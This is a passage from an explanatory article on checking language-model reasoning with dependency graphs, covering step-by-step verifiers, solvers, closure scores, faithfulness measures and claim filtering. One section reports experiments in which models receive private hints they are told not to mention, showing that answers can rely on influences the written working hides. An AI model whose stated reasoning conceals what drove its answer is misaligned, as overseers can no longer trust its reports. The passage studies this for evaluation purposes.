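Stricter checking also raises more false alarms. On MATH solutions with right answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on individual steps fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged steps at these rates, independently of one another, a sound seven-step solution would pass without a flag about 55% of the time, compared with 90% when the model had all the earlier text. The false alarms probably cluster in certain solutions, so the real drop may be smaller. Even so, one flagged step is not enough reason to reject an answer.

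### Why hiding text helps a checker

Ling and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo checked solutions better when it was given less information. They tested it on 100 solutions, half of them sound and half flawed, from each of six sets of problems. When the model was given a whole solution at once, it accepted 97% of the sound ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an average of 52%, barely better than guessing.

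The researchers then had it check solutions in the Natural Program format one step at a time, giving it only the premises each step needed. It accepted 85% of the sound solutions and caught 54% of the flawed ones, for an average accuracy of 69%.

Several things changed at once in that comparison, so a further test changed only the amount of text. The model again checked Natural Program solutions one step at a time, but saw all the facts from the question and all the earlier steps. It averaged 57%, so cutting the irrelevant text accounts for 12 points. Without an example of how to check a step, the model averaged only 53%, even with the shorter text.

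Ling and colleagues suspect that irrelevant premises distract the model. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unnecessary details make models worse at solving word problems. In their own tests, models given the full text tended to mark steps as correct.

The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied judged a sum partly by whether it matched the conclusion, which suggests another reason. A checker given only 48 × 5 = 250 from answer C has no other 250 to compare it with, so it has to do the multiplication. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

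Checking one step at a time can also hide the final answer from the grader, and graders tend to be lenient when they know the answer is right. That can't be why PARC did better, because the method it was compared with also gave the model only the text up to the step being checked.

Hiding text from the checker doesn't help when all of it is relevant. One of the six sets asked the model to join the last letters of several words. According to Ling and colleagues, each step in this task depends on all the earlier ones, and the checker scored 51% whether it saw the whole solution or one step at a time.

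It also doesn't help when the model has misread a word. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets 27 more pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The question is how many pennies she has now. The answer is 63, but the model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. The arithmetic is valid if "pennies" means an amount of money instead of a kind of coin, and the checker missed the mistake.

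### How large should a step be?

Graph of Verification, the method in Fang and colleagues' paper, lets the user choose how much to check at a time. It puts the steps in topological order, so each comes after all its premises, and a language model checks them in that order. A step passes only if all its premises have passed and it follows from them. The check stops at the first failure, so for answer C it would report 48 × 5 = 250 as the error. In the worked examples, if every step passes, the model also checks whether the last step answers the question. A solution that correctly found the clinic's yearly appointments and stopped there would fail this final check.

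A step can be as small as one sum or as large as a paragraph. The user can also decide whether the checker receives only the direct premises or everything verified so far.

The researchers used number triangles to test single sums. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, until one number is left. Most numbers in a row belong to two pairs, so the graph isn't a tree when a triangle starts with more than two numbers. In about half of the solutions, a program changed one digit in one result. In one example, it changed the result of 22,218 + 21,091 from 43,309 to 43,209. The next sum correctly added the wrong number, 43,209, so that sum has an accumulation error.

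They scored the checkers by combining the share of correct solutions they accepted with the share of flawed ones in which they found the first error. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so a checker needs both to be high. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Starting numbers | Sums to check | Whole solution at once | One sum at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
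| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

When the model checked the whole solution, its instructions also told it to examine every equation, and it wrote as if it had. But it evidently didn't check them as well as when it saw them one at a time.

A calculator would have done this checking perfectly. The checker was also given only the calculation, so it would have missed a number copied from the wrong place, but none of the planted errors were of that kind. The experiment is good evidence that models do poorly when they check a long solution all at once, but weaker evidence that a graph helps them find errors a calculator can't.

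Ordinary solutions are harder to divide up, so Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a step and let the checker see all the paragraphs it had already accepted. One solution calculates the cost of snowshoes for six sled dogs at $12 a pair. It correctly counts 24 legs but then assigns a pair to each leg, which gives $288 instead of $144. The checker accepted this solution when it read the whole thing at once, but stopped at the error about pairs when it read one paragraph at a time.

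On the solutions that experts had marked for PROCESSBENCH, Qwen2.5-72B got these F1 scores:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 75.6 | 60.7 |
| PARC | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Graph of Verification | 80.3 | 75.2 |

This seems to contradict the case for hiding text, because the method that showed the checker more of the solution did better than PARC. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picking premises out of loose prose, which means a method that relies on them will sometimes leave out something the checker needs. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in the size of their steps. Fang and colleagues also took PARC's scores from its authors' public reply to reviewers, because the code wasn't available at the time.

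Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, later compared the methods on 400 GSM8K solutions with several models as checkers. The most recent was DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sound solutions accepted | First error found in flawed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| PARC | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Graph of Verification | 95.3% | 79.7% |

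With this model, checking a paragraph at a time cut false alarms from about 21% to 5% but didn't find more errors. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method found the same number of errors as checking the whole solution and raised slightly more false alarms. How much a graph helps therefore depends on the model that does the checking.

A pass from DeepSeek-V3.2 with Graph of Verification multiplies the odds that the working is sound by at least 4.7 (95.3 / 20.3). For whole solutions, the figure is at least 4.1. Both are minimums because flagging a flawed solution at the wrong step counted as missing the error.

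The same comparison included medical reasoning, where a wrong statement can seem reasonable on its own. On those problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 with Graph of Verification accepted only 59% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 34% of the flawed ones. The method's success on school maths therefore does not show that it will work in subjects where it is less clear which statements follow from others.

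Checking in small steps also costs more because it takes many more model queries. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it cost about 3 to 10 times as much as checking whole solutions, though the small-step check of all 400 GSM8K solutions still cost only $0.36.

### Letting a solver test the links

*FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, describes a method in which a language model translates the text into formal logic and a separate program, called a solver, checks whether a step follows from its premises. The solver looks for a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows.

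For answer E, the premises are that the clinic books 12,000 appointments a year and that patients miss 15% of them. The solver looks for a case in which both premises are true and the number of missed appointments isn't 2,400. It finds one, with 1,800 missed appointments, so 2,400 doesn't follow. For answer B, it would look for a case in which the number isn't 1,800 and find none.

The solver is exact, but the translation it works from may contain errors. On artificial logic puzzles, FoVer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.5% to 95.5%. On a sample of real model answers to questions that rely on everyday knowledge, GPT-4o alone judged the logic correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with at most 59.2% for FoVer. Ordinary writing leaves many assumptions unstated, and a solver can use only those the translation includes. *VeriCoT* (2025) makes such failures easier to spot by separating contradictions,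 unsupported steps and steps it can't translate.

### Following an error back to its source

The step that fails a check may not be the one that caused the problem, because a mistaken assumption can look reasonable until a later step conflicts with it. Wang and colleagues therefore have the checker test whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports what comes next. The method then rewrites each suspect step to see whether the conflict disappears. The benefit was modest on the GSM8K solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the checker, this method found the first error in 80.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 79.7% for Graph of Verification. With Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 76.8% and 71.0%, but the method accepted fewer sound solutions than Graph of Verification did.

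*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws a model's chain of thought as a graph so that people can also follow the arrows themselves. It finds premises with PARC's aggregative approach, tests the links with a solver and looks up factual claims on the web. It marks faulty steps in red and puts a red outline around any step that depends on one.

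A mathematics student used a dependency graph on a 97-step solution. The final answer had a red outline, so she followed the red lines back from it to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

Another participant traced an answer about a baseball player back to a statistic that the model had recalled with the words "I'm not sure". Later steps used the figure as fact, though the model had found no new evidence for it.

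The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers didn't test whether participants found more errors with it than by reading the plain text. Some participants said the drawing became hard to read when many lines crossed.

Chen and colleagues measured the automatic checks separately, on 13 long chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. When GPT-5 judged the sentences from a simple prompt, without a graph, it found 66% of the faulty ones, and about 43% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. The researchers chose to catch more errors, accepting more false alarms. The solver rejects a step over any small leap or unstated assumption, and the tool also flags a factual claim when its web search finds conflicting sources or none.

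## What can the shape of a dependency graph not tell us?

Answers B, C, D and F in the clinic example have graphs of the same shape, although B and F are right and C and D are wrong. A false starting fact, such as the 52 weeks in answer D, does not change the graph's shape. A reader who checked only whether the steps connect would accept all four answers.

A solution can also be fully connected but stop too early. *DAG-Math* describes how this could happen on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A sequence starts with a whole number, and each new term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself) of the term before. The task is to find every starting number that lets the sequence go on for ever. Six does, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the sequence repeats. A model could correctly find every number that repeats like this and give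 only those as its answer. But 72 also works, because its three largest proper divisors, 36, 24 and 18, add up to 78, which then repeats (39 + 26 + 13 = 78). Every step before the model's final answer would be true and would connect to it, but the answer would be wrong because it doesn't follow from those steps.

These examples show that a well-connected graph can end in a wrong number, but not whether right answers tend to have better-connected graphs than wrong ones.

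### Right answers with loose ends

*DAG-Math* calls a solution logically closed if every step except the final answer has at least one arrow leading out of it. The arrows never form a loop, so following them forward from any step of a closed solution must end at the final answer. A closed solution therefore has no off-path steps. If its answer is also right, the researchers call it "perfect reasoning", and they score a model by how often it achieves this:

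perfect reasoning rate = average of (closed × right)

Here "closed" is 1 for a closed solution and 0 otherwise, and "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A solution therefore scores 0 if its answer is wrong or if it has even one unused step.

The researchers had five models solve problems from three 2025 competitions, 32 times each, in a format that lists the premises of every step. On the AIME, the results were:

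| Model | Right | Right and closed | Share of right answers that were closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.5% | 20.9% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% | 63% |

The models differ a lot in accuracy but little in their perfect reasoning rates. The researchers conclude that searching among approaches inflates accuracy, while the models' ability to reason cleanly is about the same. Switching on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode raised its accuracy to 64.0% and its perfect reasoning rate to 35.9%, which narrowed the gap between the two measures but didn't close it.

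About two thirds of Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers in the table had a loose end, but that doesn't make them unsound, because an unused step doesn't weaken the steps that support the answer. Longer solutions also have more chances to contain an unused step, and Gemini's right answers averaged 30 steps, compared with 16 for GPT-4.1. The more serious limitation for a reader is that the score covers only right answers. We would also need to know how often wrong answers were closed to work out a likelihood ratio.

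In one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions, 8 of the 33 steps are loose ends, meaning that no later step cites them. The problem asks for the area of a seven-sided figure made by reflecting points of a triangle. Two of the loose ends state the order of the points along the triangle's sides, which later steps use to add up lengths without citing it. Four more are side remarks or lengths that no other step uses.

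The last two steps belong to a method that the model abandoned. It had found that the figure loses two pieces of the triangle, with areas of 12 and 120, and gains their mirror images, which have the same areas. It then switched to coordinates and got 588. Finishing the earlier method would have given the same answer, because the triangle's area is also 588 and 588 − 12 − 120 + 12 + 120 = 588. These two steps would therefore have supported the answer, although they were among the steps that kept the solution from a perfect score.

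### Who draws the arrows?

In these tests, the model that wrote the solution also listed the premises. Its instructions said that a later step must use every earlier one, so the score partly measures how well a model follows that instruction. A model can also comply by adding a weak arrow. The researchers built a separate collection of 2,894 closed solutions and checked 50 by hand. In one, an arrow led from the statement that Lauren plays basketball with her friends to the number of baskets she makes.

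GPT-4.1 also solved the AIME problems in its own format, and three models drew the arrows afterwards. It got 25.7% of the answers right. Its perfect reasoning rate was 10.4% when it drew the arrows itself, 7.8% when Gemini 2.5 Flash drew them and 4.7% when o4-mini did. So for the same solutions, the share of right answers that counted as perfect ranged from 40% to 18%, depending on which model drew the arrows.

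A looser version of the score gives credit for the proportion of steps that have an arrow leading out. This score was nearly the same for all three models, and it implies that about 93% to 96% of the steps in right answers were used. The solutions averaged about 40 steps, so the strict score often depended on a few arrows.

Other evidence suggests that models mostly agree on the arrows. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash draw graphs of the same maths solutions. On a scale where 1 means identical arrows, each pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.95. This is reassuring, but models can also agree because they all misread a step in the same way.

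*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* compares recovered arrows with known ones. The researchers took 500 logic puzzles whose proofs list the premises of every step, and had three sizes of GPT-5.4 recover the arrows from the text. Most of the graphs matched the proofs exactly. But the puzzles are artificial, and their solutions are numbered proofs. Ordinary prose leaves more unsaid, such as the order of points that the Gemini solution never cites.

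An answer can have more than one correct dependency graph. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, point out that if a claim follows from either of two earlier claims, an arrow from either one gives a valid graph. Suppose an answer to the clinic question calculates 240 × 50 = 12,000 and then checks it with 48 × 250 = 12,000, because the clinic opens 250 days a year. Deriving the 1,800 takes only one of these calculations. A graph that lists the fewest possible premises will leave the other off the path, even though agreement between the two methods is a reason for more confidence.

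### Does the model rely on the arrows?

An arrow means that one step supports another, but the model may not have used that support when it wrote the later step. The tests of faithfulness described earlier alter the text to see whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues instead use a dependency graph to choose different parts of the text to remove, then compare the model's predictions.

For each step, they look at how the model predicts the step's tokens in three situations:

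- after the question and all the earlier steps;
- after the question and only the premises in the graph;
- after the question alone.

If removing the steps that aren't premises changes the model's predictions, the model was relying on something the graph doesn't show. If removing the premises as well changes the predictions further, the model was relying on those premises.

To measure the change, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For predictions *p* and *r* over possible tokens *v*, it is

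KL(*p* ‖ *r*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *r*(*v*))

Call the three sets of predictions *p*(all), *p*(premises) and *p*(none). Adding up over the tokens in a step,

D₁ = Σ KL(*p*(all) ‖ *p*(premises))

D₂ = Σ KL(*p*(premises) ‖ *p*(none))

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose the model gives 1,800, the last figure in answer B, a probability of 90% with both the 240 and the 12,000 in its context, 80% with only the 12,000, and 20% with only the question. These probabilities are invented, and all other values are treated as a single alternative. Then D₁ is about 0.04 and D₂ about 0.83, so the unfaithfulness is roughly 4%. Nearly all the model's reliance on earlier steps is on the 12,000, the step that the graph lists.

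For a whole solution, Liu and colleagues add up D₁ and D₂ over all the steps. They also separate the answer-reaching steps, from which arrows lead to the final answer, from the off-path steps. This divides the total into four parts:

| | Answer-reaching steps and the final answer | Off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance beyond the premises in the graph (D₁) | *a* | *b* |
| Reliance on the premises in the graph (D₂) | *c* | *d* |

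The solution's unfaithfulness is (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Its inefficiency, the share of the reliance that goes into off-path steps, is (*b* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). A long digression may add little to the inefficiency if the model could have written it without the earlier steps.

"Unfaithful" is a strong word for some of what this measures. In the clinic answer with two routes to 12,000, the graph might list only one as a premise. If the model relied on both, its reliance on the unlisted one would count as unfaithful, even though the answer shows both.

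The study used open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which wrote numbered steps in a fixed layout. The measure needs the model's token probabilities, so readers can't apply it to a typical chatbot reply.

### Hints that leave the graph unchanged

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues planted private information in the prompt and told the model that it could use the information but must not mention it. In one version, an expert endorsed the answer the model had given before. This should affect mainly the final answer. In another, the model received an outline of its earlier solution, which should affect all the steps. For Qwen3-30B, unfaithfulness changed as follows:

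| Questions | Final answer: no hint | Final answer: endorsed | Whole solution: no hint | Whole solution: outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Wikipedia questions | 5.5% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

The scores moved in the expected direction, though the outline had only a small effect on the maths. In a third version, the expert rejected the earlier answer, and the researchers looked at cases where the model changed that answer. Qwen3-30B's results were too noisy to draw much from. For Ministral-3-8B on the Wikipedia questions, unfaithfulness rose from 15% to 33% for the final answer and from 22% to 32% for the whole solution.

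One problem was to find the area inside the curve x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. Qwen3-30B rearranged the equation, completed the squares, found a radius of 5 and answered 25π. When its prompt included the endorsement, it wrote the same four valid steps, and the graph was the same chain. But the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from almost zero to 12.5%, a difference that neither the graph's shape nor the working shows.

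The evidence is indirect because the measure compares the effects of earlier steps, and the hint isn't one of those steps. If the hint stays in the prompt during scoring, it may also make the premises less necessary for predicting the answer. That would lower D₂ and raise the unfaithfulness score even if the model didn't rely more on other steps.

### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues found that the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about it, which they measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets, where 1 means that both measures put the answers in the same order and 0 means that there is no such tendency. The unfaithfulness of the whole solution showed no clear link to uncertainty.

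Some of this correlation may exist because both measures use the same predictions. If a model gives the same token almost all the probability with or without the extra steps, its uncertainty and D₁ will both be close to zero.

Unfaithfulness was much less useful for finding wrong answers. For Qwen3-30B, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher final-answer score than a randomly chosen right one about 44% of the time on both maths sets and 63% on the Wikipedia questions. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50%. For the other models, the figure was between 49% and 60%.

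Uncertainty about the last line and errors in the answer don't always occur together. In answer D, for example, the mistake comes before the last step, so a model can have little uncertainty about that step and rely on exactly the premises in the graph.

On MATH, Qwen3-30B relied on the listed premises more when it was wrong. In a random pair of one wrong and one right response, D₂ for the final answer was higher in the wrong one 76% of the time, although the pattern was weaker in the other models. The pattern may arise because the model is more likely to get easy questions right, and it can often predict their answers without its written steps.

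Inefficiency was also a poor guide to correctness. On the maths questions, a random wrong answer had a higher inefficiency score than a random right one between 49% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. The one larger result was 65%, when Qwen3-30B chose its own layout for the MATH problems. Readers usually see answers in the model's own layout, so off-path reasoning may be a slightly better warning sign in practice than the main results suggest.

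### Taking out the off-path steps

Liu and colleagues also deleted the off-path steps and had the models give their final answers again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. The two exceptions were on the Wikipedia questions, where Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points and Ministral-3-8B lost 1.3. Perhaps the graphs for those questions lacked some arrows, so the deletion removed facts the models needed.

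So the off-path steps seldom mattered on the maths questions once the rest of the solution was written. Many solutions probably had no such steps to remove, which would also keep the changes small. The test can't show whether a model needed a dead end to find the method that worked.

With an instruction to avoid unnecessary reasoning, Qwen3-30B's inefficiency on MATH fell from 36% to 18%. This comparison covers only questions where the model's original solution had off-path steps. On some of these questions, a second attempt would probably have had fewer such steps even without the instruction, so the instruction may not have caused the whole drop.

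In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, either unchanged or with the off-path steps removed. Its inefficiency on new MATH problems was 16.8% after training on the unchanged solutions and 10.0% after training on the pruned ones, but its accuracy was 78.2% in both cases.

### Merging the graphs of several attempts

One graph shows how a single solution fits together. Comparing several might show which parts are reliable, if different attempts tend to make different mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* uses this idea in a method called CRAFT, which has four stages:

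1. The model solves the problem five times.
2. Software removes steps whose wording has unusually little in common with the rest.
3. A language model draws a graph of each attempt, and software merges the five graphs, dropping the arrows with too little support.
4. The model writes a new solution, following the merged graph from premises to conclusion.

Each arrow gets a weight of up to 1 in each attempt that contains it and 0 in the others. An arrow is removed if its average weight over the five attempts is below 0.3. An arrow that appears in only one attempt can average at most 0.2, so it is always removed.

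The method did better on competition maths than a single chain of thought or a vote among several answers:

| Model and problems | One chain of thought | Most common answer | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 33.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 44.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Omni-MATH | 45.1% | 55.1% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OlympiadBench | 61.6% | 63.8% | 73.4% |

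Agreement between attempts seems to explain only part of the gain. Starting from one attempt instead of five lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 6.1 points in these four settings, and leaving out the graph lowered it by 0.4 to 9.5 points. Rewriting the solution from scratch, one step at a time, may account for much of the rest.

The researchers warn that attempts can agree and still be wrong. If most attempts share a mistake, merging them can reinforce it. For example, if four of five attempts at the clinic problem use 52 weeks, merging would probably keep the 52 and could drop the correct 50 because it appears only once.

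### Removing a claim and everything that rests on it

A graph can also help decide what to delete from an answer. In earlier work, Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim for confidence and removed the ones below a cut-off. This works for a list of separate facts, but in a calculation it can remove a premise and leave the step that needs it.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues show this with a problem about four points on a straight line, whose coordinates involve two unknown numbers, *p* and *q*. The model set two expressions for the slope equal and correctly found that *p* = 8. It then got −16.5 for *q* instead of −21.5, so its answer for *p* + *q* was wrong. Filtering claim by claim removed the errors but also removed one of the two expressions for the slope. The next line, which set them equal, then referred to an expression that was no longer there.

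Their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim rests on, according to a graph drawn by GPT-4o. They call the goal "coherent factuality", which means that each remaining claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

The cut-off comes from a statistical technique called split conformal prediction. People first mark the claims in a sample of *n* answers. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off that leaves no errors, and then they sort these cut-offs. If α is the error rate they are willing to accept, they choose the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In the standard form of the guarantee, the chance that a new answer has no errors left after filtering is

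at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1 / (*n* + 1)

With 99 marked answers and an accepted error rate of 10%, Rubin-Toles and colleagues would use the 90th cut-off, and the chance would be between 90% and 91%. On maths problems, they reached 90% by their stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

The guarantee holds on average across answers, so the filter could do better than 90% on easy problems and worse on hard ones. The guarantee also assumes that the new problems come from the same mix as the marked ones.

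The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the filtered answer will contain the number the reader wanted. In the problem about the line, a correct filter has to remove the wrong value of *p* + *q*, which leaves sound working but no final answer. For answer C, removing 48 × 5 = 250 would also remove the 12,500 and the 1,875, which depend on it, leaving nothing.
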